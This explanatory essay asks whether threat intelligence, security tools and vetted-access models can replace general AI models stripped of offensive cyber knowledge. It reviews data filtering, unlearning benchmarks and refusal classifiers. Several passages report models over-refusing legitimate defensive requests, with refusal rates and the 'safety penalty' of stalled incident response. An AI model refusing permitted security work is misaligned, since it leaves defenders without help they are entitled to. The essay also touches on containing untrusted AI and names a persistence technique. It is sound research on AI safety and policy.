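# Threat intelligence and security tools as substitutes for AI models that lack offensive cyber knowledge

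## The work of defenders, and how a model can lack offensive knowledge

General AI models learn from enormous collections of text that include a good deal about breaking into computers, including write-ups of software flaws, malware source code, hacking tutorials, and accounts of past intrusions. A model trained on this material could help a criminal. Some developers therefore leave dangerous knowledge out of their models, or consider doing so, while others train the model as usual and then block certain requests. Either policy is awkward in cybersecurity because the people who defend computer networks have to study attacks. If a general model can't help them with that, they need another source, and there are many. Security companies publish reports on attackers, public databases list known software flaws, and specialized tools take suspicious files apart. Whether these could replace what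 the model lacks depends on what defenders need to know and why the model can't help.

Offensive cyber knowledge means knowing how to find and exploit weaknesses in systems, write malware (malicious software) and move through a network unnoticed. The word "offensive" describes the subject matter and implies nothing about the person asking about it.

### Three jobs

A malware analyst works out what a suspicious file does. SANS Institute's *Malware Analysis*, a reference poster from a security training organization, lists questions the analyst has to answer, including what threat the file poses and what its mechanics reveal about the adversary's goals. BRICKSTORM, a recent example, is a backdoor (a hidden way back into a system) that Chinese state-sponsored attackers used to stay inside their victims' networks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) analyzed eight samples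 from victim organizations. According to WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) Malware Analysis Report*, a summary for water utilities, the malware automatically reinstalls or restarts itself if something disrupts it. An analyst who misses that feature will write cleanup instructions that don't work.

CISA (2025) worked with the US National Security Agency and Canada's Cyber Centre to publish indicators of compromise from the analysis. These are traces of an attack that a defender can search for, such as an internet address or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents). The agencies also published detection rules in two standard formats: YARA, which matches patterns in files, and Sigma, which matches events in system logs.

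An incident responder is called in when someone suspects a break-in. If a company finds malware on an accountant's laptop, for example, the responder has to establish how it got there, whether the same intruder has reached the file server, and what to remove so that the intruder can't return. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tells responders to reconstruct the sequence of events, find the root cause, and look for signs of persistence (an attacker's means of keeping access) on other potential targets as well as on the machines known to be affected. According to the guide, a superficial search can let the incident continue indefinitely on machines that nobody is watching. This work requires knowing how intruders behave. CISA's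 official job description, *Cyber Defense Incident Responder*, lists as required knowledge the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance through maintaining access to covering tracks, and specific classes of software weakness.

Clients pay a penetration tester to attack them. A hospital might ask whether an outsider could get from its public website to its patient records. The tester finds that the web server runs a version with a known vulnerability, obtains or writes an exploit (code or input that turns the vulnerability into unauthorized access or control), tries it with the hospital's permission, and shows how far it leads. Of the three jobs, this one is closest to the attacker's. O*NET OnLine's *Penetration Testers*, a US occupational profile that scores tasks by importance, gives 77 to tests that simulate the techniques of known attackers and 71 to tests that exploit device vulnerabilities.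 The top score, 96, is for documenting the findings. A model with no offensive knowledge could still help with a fair amount of that, and with the coordination and after-action reviews that fill part of a responder's week. Substitutes for offensive knowledge therefore need to cover only part of these jobs, but it is the part people hire these specialists to do.

### The same question from both sides

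Intruders who plan to stay on a computer look for a way to make their malware start again by itself after a restart. One old method on Windows uses the Registry, the database where the system keeps its settings. Registry entries called Run keys list programs that Windows should launch when a user logs in, so malware that adds itself to the list starts again at the next login.

This is a technique (a named way for attackers to achieve a step) with its own page in ATT&CK, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue. MITRE's *Boot or Logon Autostart Execution* (2020) names malware that uses it and notes that attackers may disguise the entries as legitimate programs. *Detecting the Most Popular MITRE Persistence Method* (2025), by the security company Nextron Systems, counts 54 attacker groups in MITRE's data that use it.

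Both an attacker who wants to persist and the responder with the accountant's laptop need to know which registry keys Windows reads, how to write to them, and what an inconspicuous entry looks like. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives "how does this persistence mechanism work?" as a question that reads the same from either side, though the purpose differs. MITRE's *Detect Registry and Startup Folder Persistence (Windows)* (2025) advises watching for changes to these keys that point to new or unusual programs, followed by a program running from an odd folder. Writing that advice requires understanding the attack. If anything, the responder has to know more than the intruder, because the responder has to check for every mechanism the intruder might have chosen, while the intruder needs only one that works.

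### Four ways a general model can fail to help

A model can fail to help the responder for four reasons. The obvious remedy, pasting a relevant document into the prompt, addresses only some of them.

The developer may have filtered hazardous text out of the data before training, so that the model never learns from it. Giving such a filtered model a document with the missing knowledge should help. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that filtered biology models did well on questions they otherwise lacked the knowledge to answer once the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The paper suggests that a provider could therefore open databases of dual-use knowledge (the kind that serves both good and harmful ends) to trusted users only. A page on Run keys should help a filtered model in the same way. However, most security work is much harder than answering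 a multiple-choice question from a passage that contains the answer.

Withholding training is a milder approach, in which the developer doesn't deliberately train the model on cyber tasks but may leave security text in the general data. *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's announcement of a 2026 model, describes this policy and its uneven result. Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5, the company's stronger cyber model at the time, at finding vulnerabilities but remains far behind it at exploiting them. In the technical documentation for Opus 5, Anthropic attributes the model's cyber skill to general gains in capability. The company went further with an earlier model, Opus 4.7. ITPro quotes it as saying that it experimented during training with efforts to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities. A document can give a model without cyber training a missing fact, such as the details of a vulnerability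 disclosed last week, but it probably helps less with a missing skill. Someone who has read a good account of an exploit can't necessarily build one, and there is no obvious reason why a model with little practice should be different.

Unlearning alters a trained model so that it no longer shows knowledge it has learned. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal processing of hazardous examples while leaving its processing of harmless ones unchanged. When O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their filtered models, the models tended to answer biology questions incorrectly even when given a passage containing the answer. Further training on hazardous text, combined with the passage, overcame every defence they tried, but this requires the ability to retrain the model. Other unlearning methods may behave differently, so a document may or may not help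 an unlearned model.

A model can refuse a request whether or not it has the knowledge to answer. Either the model declines, or a separate filter blocks the request. Anthropic put classifiers (programs that sort requests into allowed and blocked) on Opus 5 that let it look for vulnerabilities in source code but block penetration testing, exploit generation and the scanning of compiled programs. Verified security workers get a version of the same model with fewer restrictions. Giving the model a document doesn't remove the filter, and a threat report full of words like "payload" and "exploit" could plausibly make a block more likely. Stating good intent can also increase refusals. Campbell and colleagues examined requests from students defending live systems in a US competition, and the models refused 21.8% of the requests that mentioned authorization, against 11.6% of those that didn't. When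 the researchers removed the mention of authorization from the first group, refusals fell to 13.7%. The three models date from 2024, so current models may do better, but informing a model is still different from unblocking it.

More than one of these causes can apply to the same model. Opus 5 had no deliberate cyber training and is also behind classifiers, so a penetration tester who gets no exploit from it can't always tell which is the cause. A rough check is to paste in the relevant document and ask again. A better answer suggests that the model lacked knowledge, while an unchanged refusal suggests a block. This check is less reliable for a model that has undergone unlearning, which may answer badly both times. Most of the field evidence so far comes from models that refuse. It shows which kinds of help defenders miss, but it is much weaker evidence about what a model that lacks the knowledge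 could do if given the right document.

### What could take the model's place

Much of what defenders would turn to is called threat intelligence, which is collected information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. Attack catalogues such as ATT&CK sort known techniques and link them to the groups and malware that use them. Vendor reports and government reports like the BRICKSTORM analysis describe particular attackers or campaigns in more detail, usually with indicators that readers can search for.

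Vulnerability databases are built from CVE records, public entries that each give a known software vulnerability a number and a description. Testing tools check systems for such weaknesses, and some include ready-made exploits. A sandbox runs a suspicious file on an isolated system and records what the file does, which produces new evidence rather than retrieving what is already catalogued.

Defenders can also use other AI models. A specialist security model is one that its developer has trained further, or tuned, for security work. Some are open-weight, so a security team can download the model's parameters and run it on its own machines. Vetted access gives verified security workers a model with fewer restrictions. This directly addresses a model's refusals, but it would not help if the model had never learned the material, unless the scheme also provided a different model or the missing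 documents.

How much any of these helps a defender depends on which of three kinds of task the defender faces, and the accountant's laptop can illustrate all three. Asking which malware families use Run keys is a lookup task: somebody has recorded the fact and the defender has to find it. Deciding whether a strange entry on this laptop belongs to an intruder or to a badly written printer driver is an interpretation task, which means explaining unfamiliar evidence. A construction task calls for something new, such as a detection rule or a test exploit. One example is *Startup or Run Key Registry Modification*, a detection rule published by the security software company Elastic. Much of its text consists of exceptions, for Windows' own installer and for particular entries that Microsoft's OneDrive setup program writes, because a rule that raised an alarm at every change to a Run key would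 overwhelm its users with false alarms. Knowing the attack is perhaps half of what it takes to write such a rule, and the other half is knowing what normal machines do.

A task that requires interpretation can become a lookup once someone publishes the answer. *Beginner's guide to malware analysis and reverse engineering* (Fishbein, 2025) points out that a full analysis of a file may be unnecessary if another researcher has already documented it. This strengthens the case for substitutes when many defenders face the same malware, but does little for the first organization to encounter new malware.

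The right kind of source must also be accurate, current and fast enough. A wrong answer about where an intruder hides leaves the intruder in place, and 70% of the penetration testers in the O*NET OnLine profile rate exactness as extremely important in their work. Sources also go out of date. Nelson and colleagues dropped the detailed how-to instructions from their guide because the details of incident response change too often for a single static publication to keep up, and the BRICKSTORM report needed indicators for three more samples about two weeks after it first appeared. Speed matters because nine in ten testers in the O*NET profile face strict deadlines at least once a week, and a responder with an intruder still in the network has even less time.

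The available staff must also be able to use the tool. A reverse-engineering tool may be right for analyzing a file but useless to a small company's only IT administrator. Fishbein observes that even some security analysts lack the expertise or resources for an exhaustive investigation.

Defenders also need to be able to get access to the source. Under Anthropic's vetted access scheme, the *Cyber Verification Program*, both individuals and organizations can apply for the tier that covers malware analysis and incident response, and a decision is due in about two days. Only organizations can apply for the tier that covers penetration testing and exploit development. The target for a decision on that tier is two weeks, but high demand has made the wait longer.

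## Three views on whether other sources can fill the gap

People who have considered leaving offensive cyber knowledge out of general models disagree about what defenders would do instead. Some expect the catalogues, reports and tools that defenders already use to be enough. Others expect these to fall short, because much of defence consists of reasoning about attacks, which a catalogue can't do. A third view is that defenders should have capable models of their own, while the general model is left without the knowledge. Few people hold any of these views in a pure form. The most detailed proposal for excluding cyber data is based on the assumptions that most people never need the knowledge and that professionals can have separate models.

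### Existing sources are enough

That proposal is *On excluding dangerous information from training*, a forum post from about 2023 by ShayBenMoshe, a mathematician with a background in cybersecurity research. ShayBenMoshe proposes using a small classifier to find offensive material and remove it from the training data of the most capable models. The material to remove includes every CVE record, explanations of whole classes of software flaw, the techniques for exploiting them, and operating system protections against those techniques. It also includes text about security tools such as Metasploit (a collection of ready-made exploits) and IDA (a program for taking compiled code apart). Technical accounts of real break-ins are a more debatable inclusion.

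Defenders rely on much of this material. IDA is a standard tool for malware analysts, and a hospital's IT department uses CVE numbers to work out which patches it needs. ShayBenMoshe still expects the loss to be small, because most legitimate users never work with the material and it is narrow enough to remove without making the model much worse at anything else. Penetration testers, scientists and militaries do need it, and they could train narrow models.

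The stronger claim, that defenders could manage with what is already published, needs further premises. One is that defenders did this work before they had language models. MITRE's page on Run keys, for example, dates from 2020, and responders could read it then. Another is that published records are better evidence than a model's output. A responder can cite the page in an incident report, and MITRE can correct an error in it for every reader with one edit. An error that a model has learned remains until the developer trains it out, and the user has no page to check it against.

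The argument also assumes that the general public doesn't need exploit knowledge in a chatbot and, less obviously, that a developer can remove this knowledge without ruining the model's programming ability. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of forum notes by *Deep Ignorance*'s first author, O'Brien (2026) was interested in testing how well developers can filter out offensive cyber knowledge while keeping ordinary software engineering skill. He thought it might be difficult, but he had thought the same about biology. A reader had suggested the much cruder approach of removing all data about programming. O'Brien was mainly interested in controlling AI systems rather than in helping defenders. Many proposed methods for controlling an untrusted AI system rely on computer security, so a system that knows less about breaking security should be easier to contain.

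The replies under O'Brien's notes also include a remark by Sarah Edwards, a British MP, who questioned at a parliamentary hearing in October 2026 why models have to learn from everything in the world if the public sector will use them for specific tasks. The question is reasonable for a model that answers letters for a tax office, but less helpful for a national cyber agency, whose specific task involves the offensive cyber knowledge these models lack.

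A commenter on ShayBenMoshe's post objected that a model without cybersecurity knowledge would write insecure code, and that users in a hurry would ignore any warning about it. ShayBenMoshe replied that secure programming requires different knowledge from attacking. Programmers have to know the common kinds of mistake, and ShayBenMoshe would keep those in the data, at least for models that write code. Programmers don't need to know the specific flaws found in the last few years, which attackers can use against systems that their owners haven't patched yet. The reply is convincing about programmers, and it narrows the original proposal, which would have removed explanations of common flaws as well. Neither side mentioned incident responders, for whom recent flaws matter a great deal because an intruder may have used one.

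Defenders coped before, but their attackers had no language models either, so this is the argument's weakest premise. Patrick Fussell, who heads IBM's adversary simulation work, writes in the company's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* that an inexperienced attacker who read about a new technique used to have to set up a lab, fix what went wrong and practise. Defenders used that time to prepare. Fussell thinks a mediocre model and some patience now get the same attacker most of the way. If he's right, the published record can be as good as it was in 2020 and defenders can still be worse off, because they have less time to read it.

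O'Brien has abandoned an argument that bears on the same premise. A footnote in *Deep Ignorance* suggested that a model with a search tool would add little for an attacker, who could use the search tool directly. In the autumn of 2026, O'Brien called this a failure of foresight, shaped by the chatbots of the previous summer. He wrote that he can program perfectly well himself but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. Telling a defender to read the catalogue relies on the same reasoning as the footnote. If a model adds a lot to documents that a skilled person could read alone, then documents alone are a poor replacement for a model, though they may still be a good supplement to a filtered one.

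ShayBenMoshe's post argued that a model could make up for material excluded from its training only by learning it while working, for instance from the internet, or by inventing it, and that both were some way off. Models now routinely search the web. This weakens exclusion as a safety measure, but it also means that exclusion limits defenders less, since a filtered model that can look up a CVE record loses less by not having memorized it.

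### Stored facts can't do the reasoning

People who doubt that existing sources are enough are usually thinking of tasks that require interpretation, such as deciding whether a strange registry entry on a laptop is a sign of an attack. They think these tasks need a person or system that understands attacks.

Josh Ragland, a guest on the security podcast The Hacker's Cache, said that an investigator with offensive knowledge goes straight to the likely points of entry and skips most of the checklist. Ragland estimated that this shortens the first assessment nine times out of ten and sometimes puts the investigator hours ahead of the forensics team. This is one practitioner's impression, but the mechanism is plausible. Fussell's history of the field also suggests that defenders benefit from understanding attacks. With well-known techniques for stealing Windows credentials, one person published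 the attack, another built a tool for it, and a third worked out how to detect it, which required understanding what the first had done.

The best-known recent version of the argument comes from David J. Bianco of Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence arm. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) is named for the friction caused when restrictions meant to protect the general public get in the way of legitimate security work. Bianco's examples are a model that refuses to untangle deliberately scrambled malware and one that refuses to explain a working exploit. The analyst then has to do the work by hand while the intruder carries on. Attackers avoid the penalty by choosing an open-weight model that doesn't refuse.

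In a follow-up, Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that*, Bianco connects this to his older idea that an attacker has to stay hidden at every step, while the defender needs to notice only once to start a response. That advantage shrinks if the investigation then stalls. Bianco says he isn't against restrictions as such, but he wants the defending organization to set them according to its own needs and to be able to lift particular ones temporarily when someone with authority approves.

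There are two reasons to be cautious about this argument. Cisco sells security products and services, so it may gain if security teams decide that they can't rely on general AI providers. More importantly, Bianco's argument is based on refusals. He cites Campbell and colleagues' work on refused defensive requests and the experience of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which switched to an open-weight model when its usual one refused to help investigate a break-in. The developer could have allowed the request in both cases, so applying the argument to a filtered model is an inference.

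The inference is partly sound, because the analyst loses the same time doing the work by hand whether a model refuses or doesn't know. But Bianco's remedies don't work for a model that never learned the material. Letting the organization choose its own restrictions wouldn't supply the missing knowledge. He also advises security teams to monitor how often their models refuse, but this would miss a filtered model's typical failure, which is to give a wrong answer. The analyst may then not know to look elsewhere, as they would after a refusal.

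On the other hand, a document may help a filtered model where it wouldn't help a refusing one. Bianco's argument therefore assumes that a model with good general reasoning and the right documents still can't reason well about attacks, which Bianco's evidence doesn't test. A commenter on O'Brien's summary of *Deep Ignorance* suspected that a clever enough model might reconstruct the missing knowledge from everything else it knows, and that the only way to stop it would be to damage its general reasoning. The commenter was worried about safety, but if the commenter is right, defenders would lose less than Bianco's argument implies.

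Bianco's claim that attackers face no penalty is also weaker than when he made it in August 2026. One of his examples of a readily available model with few restrictions was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Two months later, Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The new model can still exploit most of the flaws in Moonshot's own test, so the penalty for attackers is small. They can also keep using K3, because Moonshot had already released its full weights, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, reports.

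Bianco thinks the leading American models' lead in reasoning used to make their restrictions worth tolerating, and that open-weight models have now closed most of that gap. He may be right about reasoning in general but wrong about the work he has in mind. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes Kimi K3 as strong on general tests and weak on cyber exploits. A defender who switched to it to escape refusals would instead be limited by its weakness on exploits.

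### Defenders can have models of their own

If documents can't reason and general models shouldn't contain offensive cyber knowledge, one compromise is to have two kinds of model. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* proposed this early on, and introduced a set of questions for measuring hazardous knowledge and an unlearning method for removing it. The Center, an American non-profit, accepted that defenders need some of this knowledge. It therefore proposed giving the public the model after unlearning, while approved users, such as security professionals, would reach the unrestricted model through a controlled connection that leaves the weights with the provider.

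The AI companies' reasoning starts from the threat of criminal use. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) reports that the company had caught a criminal using Claude to build a data extortion scheme that would once have taken a whole team. The company thought that catching such people one at a time would not be enough, and that making AI good at defence would scale better and keep attackers from being the only ones to benefit. Its researchers worked to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding vulnerabilities in code, patching them, and testing simulated networks for weaknesses. They avoided improvements that clearly favoured attackers, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware.

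Sonnet 4.5 was a general model, so in 2025 Anthropic was dividing cyber work by task rather than by user. HackerOne, a vulnerability-reporting company and customer, said the model cut the time its agents took to process a new vulnerability report by 44%. But dividing by task leaves out penetration testers, whose clients pay them to exploit vulnerabilities. Anthropic moved closer to the Center's proposal with Opus 5, by withholding training and offering vetted access. If defenders need a skill that would also help criminals, and no one can separate the defensive part from the offensive part, the provider has to vet the people who use it.

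Self-hosting avoids the sorting. Bianco proposes "operational sovereignty", in which the security team has the final say over what its AI may do. The team would either keep a fallback for when its main model refuses or use a model that doesn't refuse. Moonshot makes a related case for open weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the company's argument that open models help teams audit old code that rarely gets a security review, and that cyber capability should spread gradually. Moonshot removed the security data so as not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with an open release, and it says K3.1 Pro is still behind proprietary models that have been public for at least three months. It is therefore recommending a model with reduced offensive skill to defenders, which makes sense if they mostly need to find flaws in their own code, but less sense if they need to prove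 that a flaw is exploitable.

Vetting works only if the provider can tell defenders from attackers before the incident is over. Self-hosting requires staff and hardware. Bianco himself says that building and running the most capable models in-house is unrealistic for most security teams, and that Hugging Face could switch models quickly because hosting them is its business. Governments may also restrict access to models. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, and if the final rules cover open-weight models, defenders elsewhere could lose access to some of the best ones.

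Even for those with access, choosing a model isn't simple. Cisco Talos tested 66 combinations of model and reasoning setting on security operations work and found that none was clearly best. More reasoning sometimes made the analysis worse or led the model to block the request.

All of this assumes that somebody goes on making models with the knowledge in them, which is the shakiest part of the case.

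### Where the disagreement lies

Whether other sources can fill the gap depends largely on what a model loses when security data is removed from its training. ShayBenMoshe expects it to lose only the offensive knowledge, the commenter on that post expects it to write insecure code, and the commenter on *Deep Ignorance* expects a capable model to work out the missing parts. Moonshot's result doesn't settle this, although removing the data lowered the score on its exploit test only from 90.5% to 81.0%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and Maier reports that the company took the security data out of two later stages of training. The model probably kept whatever K3 had learned before that. This is closer to withholding further security training than to filtering the data from the start, so it doesn't show how a model would do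 if it had never read about an exploit.

The views also differ on what defenders want from a general model. According to a reply to another of O'Brien's notes, language models are much better at spotting insecure code than at chaining several steps into a working exploit, so finding and patching a flaw is easier for them. If defenders mostly ask for help with finding and patching flaws, a filtered model with sound programming skills might handle many of their requests. Bianco's analysts, however, want to know what a piece of scrambled malware does, and the answer may not be in any source code they can read.

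The case for existing sources assumes a steady supply of published attacks, which may not last. Fussell expects the most advanced offensive research to move into private groups, partly because researchers don't want their work to end up in training data. Beginners' material would remain public, but security vendors that build their detections from public research would have to pay more for private partnerships. Filtering might help protect the supply of published attacks, because researchers would have one less reason to hold back if they knew that no model would learn from their work. That would require nearly every developer to filter well.

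Finally, it is unclear whether specialist models can exist without knowledgeable general ones. Some evidence suggests that general ability and exploit skill grow together. Anthropic described Claude's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities as a by-product of building a generally useful assistant. Moonshot likewise saw exploit skill rise as it trained its model harder, although it attributed the rise partly to security tasks in the training mix. Kimi K3 is evidence that a model can gain general ability without comparable exploit skill. The Decoder suggests this may be because Moonshot trained K3 largely on Claude's outputs, as a US official alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced offensive questions, so those outputs would have contained little about exploits.

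If the skills can be separated, a company could in principle start from a filtered general model and add the offensive knowledge for its vetted customers. *Deep Ignorance* gives a reason to expect this to be hard. O'Brien and his co-authors trained their filtered models on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of hazardous biology text, and the models improved but still performed well below models trained on unfiltered data. The researchers counted this as a success because it would slow down an attacker trying to restore the knowledge, but it would also slow down the maker of a specialist security model. A large company could get around the problem by using far more data, or by training an unfiltered model alongside the filtered one and giving only approved users access to it, but it would then have to guard a model that has all the dangerous knowledge.

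## What a general model loses when offensive knowledge is left out

Researchers have run several experiments on leaving hazardous text out of training, but almost all concern biology, medicine or weapons of mass destruction. For cybersecurity, there is one filtering experiment with small models, more work on unlearning, and a few commercial models whose makers limited cyber training. None of these shows what a large, capable model would be like if it had never read about an exploit, so part of the answer has to be inferred.

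### How developers filter training data

Developers who filter training data start with hundreds of millions of documents, most of them unrelated to the hazardous subject. Examining each one carefully would be impractical, so they usually run a quick test on everything and a more accurate test on whatever looks suspicious.

To build their biology filter, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model list the key terms in 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. These terms became a blocklist, and a program searched every training document for them. About 92% of documents contained too few of the terms to raise suspicion and stayed in the training data without further checks. The rest could go to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and other text. They removed the documents that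 the classifier scored above a threshold. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The second step, the classifier, matters because keywords also match harmless documents. "Pathogen" appears in weapons research and in advice on washing lettuce. For the main part of their training data, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped everything the blocklist caught, which removed 8.42% of the documents.

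Skipping the classifier would probably be worse in cybersecurity, because hacking terms such as "shell", "root", "injection" and "payload" are also everyday programming terms. A guide to running a Linux server could easily contain all four. A security filter would therefore depend heavily on its classifier to separate pages that teach an attack from pages that merely use the same words.

Document filtering also has to keep or discard each document whole. If a blog post spends four pages on setting up a mail server and two sentences on how to break into one, the filter must either lose the four useful pages or leave the two sentences in. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) avoids this choice by labelling each token separately. During training, a model predicts each next token and is adjusted after each attempt. With loss masking, the flagged tokens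 stay in the input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder also replaces them in the input. Masking keeps the surrounding sentences readable, but the model may still learn something from the flagged tokens.

Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering by training models of 521 million parameters on text from which they had filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They wanted to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, the models lost less ability in biology with token filtering than with document filtering.

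### What filtered models lost in other fields

O'Brien and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They stopped training once the unfiltered model got half the questions right on a public multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. On a harder version of the test, where the model can't compare the answer options side by side, the filtered models did no better than guessing. The filtered models showed no apparent overall loss on general tests of knowledge and common sense.

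Rathi and Radford's results are similar. After token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) scored around chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams, with no noticeable drop in biology or other subjects. When it wrote free-form answers to ordinary people's health questions, another AI model scored them about ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's.

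An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest token-filtered model after using about 1/7,000 as much computing power. Matching the largest document-filtered model took about 1/30 as much as that model had used. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging for developers who want to filter, because commercial models are far larger than those tested.

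*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that compared pairs of models, one trained on unfiltered text and the other on the same text with material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons removed. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about such weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the models lost about a third of their accuracy above chance. Performance on general knowledge, prose and code did not drop significantly. However, the filter targeted weapons text, so the code result is not evidence that a cyber filter would leave programming ability intact.

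Anthropic's researchers also found it hard to specify what a filter should look for. They compared six ways of spotting harmful documents. On test documents written by AI, a large model given written instructions did best, and it rarely missed harmful documents or flagged harmless ones. But when they added this classifier as a second check on the real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions. They suspected that real documents differ from the artificial ones, and that the line between harmful and harmless is easier to teach with labelled examples than with written instructions.

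The line between what to keep in the data and what to remove would be at least as hard to describe in cybersecurity. ShayBenMoshe's compromise was to keep common coding mistakes and remove specific recent flaws, but a good tutorial on a common mistake often uses a recent flaw as its example.

The filtered models succeeded when the prompt included the missing facts, which is the result that matters most for substitutes, but the test was narrow. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about them. The questions had to be hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial with the abstract.

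A security equivalent would be to give a filtered model a vendor's report on a malware family and ask which registry key the malware writes to. That is a lookup task, so the result is weak evidence about interpretation. But the models in the experiment were small and had no training in following instructions. A current commercial model with the same knowledge gap would probably get much more out of the same document.

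### The experiment that did filter cybersecurity text

None of these experiments removed cyber text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) cite cyber misuse as one reason to make knowledge harder to restore, but they too tested their method on medical knowledge.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) provide an exception in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They trained 800-million-parameter models on a core of web text, general scientific papers and code, plus four small specialist collections: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a programming language rare enough to stand in for a company's private code. For comparison, they trained separate filtered models, each on the core and at most one specialist collection.

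The filtered models predicted core text almost as well as a model trained on everything, but were worse at predicting text from the subjects they had missed. In a second set of runs, with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap on the missing subjects widened as the models grew, while the gap on core text stayed about the same. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns general patterns of language, which carry over to any subject, so it would learn little specialist knowledge even from the full data.

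This is the most direct evidence that a developer can leave out security text without harming the rest of the model, but it covers only a small part of offensive cyber knowledge. The security collection consisted of academic papers, and the models still trained on general web text and code, which may well have included exploit write-ups and descriptions of known flaws. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could find a bug or explain a piece of malware. In the runs with larger models, security was one of three missing subjects, and the results are averages across all three. Hacking also overlaps heavily with programming, and the researchers warn that such overlap between an unwanted ability and a wanted one may make a clean separation impossible.

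The researchers also tested incomplete labels, which a provider would have in practice. With only half of the data labelled, filtering worked much less well. The models predicted text from the subjects it was meant to remove about as well as the unfiltered model had after 85% of its training. The researchers' own method trains each specialist subject into a separate module that the provider can switch off later. It did better than filtering, with an equivalent figure of 60%. With full labels, it performed about as well as filtering for a fifth of the training cost. If this works in large models, a provider could keep the security module on for approved users and off for everyone else, which would be much cheaper than training two models.

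The amount of text to remove is not the main difficulty. *RedSage* (2026) used a classifier to find cybersecurity pages in FineWeb, a very large collection of web text, as training material for a security model. The classifier flagged about 125 million documents, roughly 0.77% of the collection. These include defensive and general security material, so a filter for offensive knowledge alone might remove less. Code collections would need separate treatment.

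The harder problem is that filtering can also remove useful text on related subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared a weak and a strict filter for removing biology from Wikipedia. The weak filter removed only the articles classified as biology. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and Earth and the environment, because these fields contain a good deal of biology. A strict cyber filter would have to remove much of the web's material on networks, operating systems and how programs use memory. A model without that material would be worse at the software work that many of its customers pay for.

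### Unlearning and the WMDP-Cyber test

There is more evidence on unlearning, because altering an existing model is far cheaper than training a new one. Most of this evidence relies on WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part of the Center for AI Safety's set of multiple-choice questions. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes GUARD-IT, a system that compares each question with groups of text on the forbidden subject. If the question is similar enough to one of these groups, the system shifts the model's internal state away from that subject before the model answers. It does not intervene on other questions. With Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, accuracy on WMDP-Cyber fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, while accuracy on MMLU, a general test covering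 57 subjects, fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%.

The table shows how many percentage points each method took off the original model's two scores. The figures for the earlier methods come from the Center for AI Safety's published results for the same model. RMU, the Center's own method, trains the model so that its internal processing of forbidden text becomes close to random noise.

| Method | Points lost on WMDP-Cyber | Points lost on MMLU |
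|---|---|---|
| GUARD-IT | 16.6 | 0.9 |
| RMU | 14.9 | 1.4 |
| SSD | 8.1 | 18.2 |
| SCRUB | 3.8 | 7.7 |
| LLMU | 3.6 | 14.2 |

Three of the earlier methods damaged general knowledge more than they reduced cyber knowledge. RMU and GUARD-IT seem to avoid this, but the MMLU average can hide the damage that matters most to defenders. Only one of MMLU's 57 subjects is computer security, so if a model lost 30 percentage points there and nothing elsewhere, an average across subjects would fall by only about half a point. Turani and colleagues give only the average for GUARD-IT. The Center for AI Safety looked at individual subjects when it introduced RMU and found that RMU preserved general computer science knowledge but also removed introductory computer security knowledge. An IT administrator at a small company would miss that introductory knowledge, though it is of little use to a serious attacker.

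A score close to 25% isn't necessarily ideal either. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, read through a sample of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions and judged that 20 of them didn't test dangerous knowledge at all. One asked which command changes the permissions of a file, and another asked which program compresses files. A model that has forgotten only the dangerous material should still get these right about as often as before. Their model, Gemma 2 9B, originally scored 58% on the test. If it guesses on the 108 dangerous questions and keeps its old accuracy on the other 20, its score should be

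(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20) / 128 ≈ 0.30

or about 30%. The harmless questions are also easier than the rest, so the right target may be higher. If the model could answer all 20, the ideal score would be about 37%, which is what Easley and Farquhar's own unlearning method achieved.

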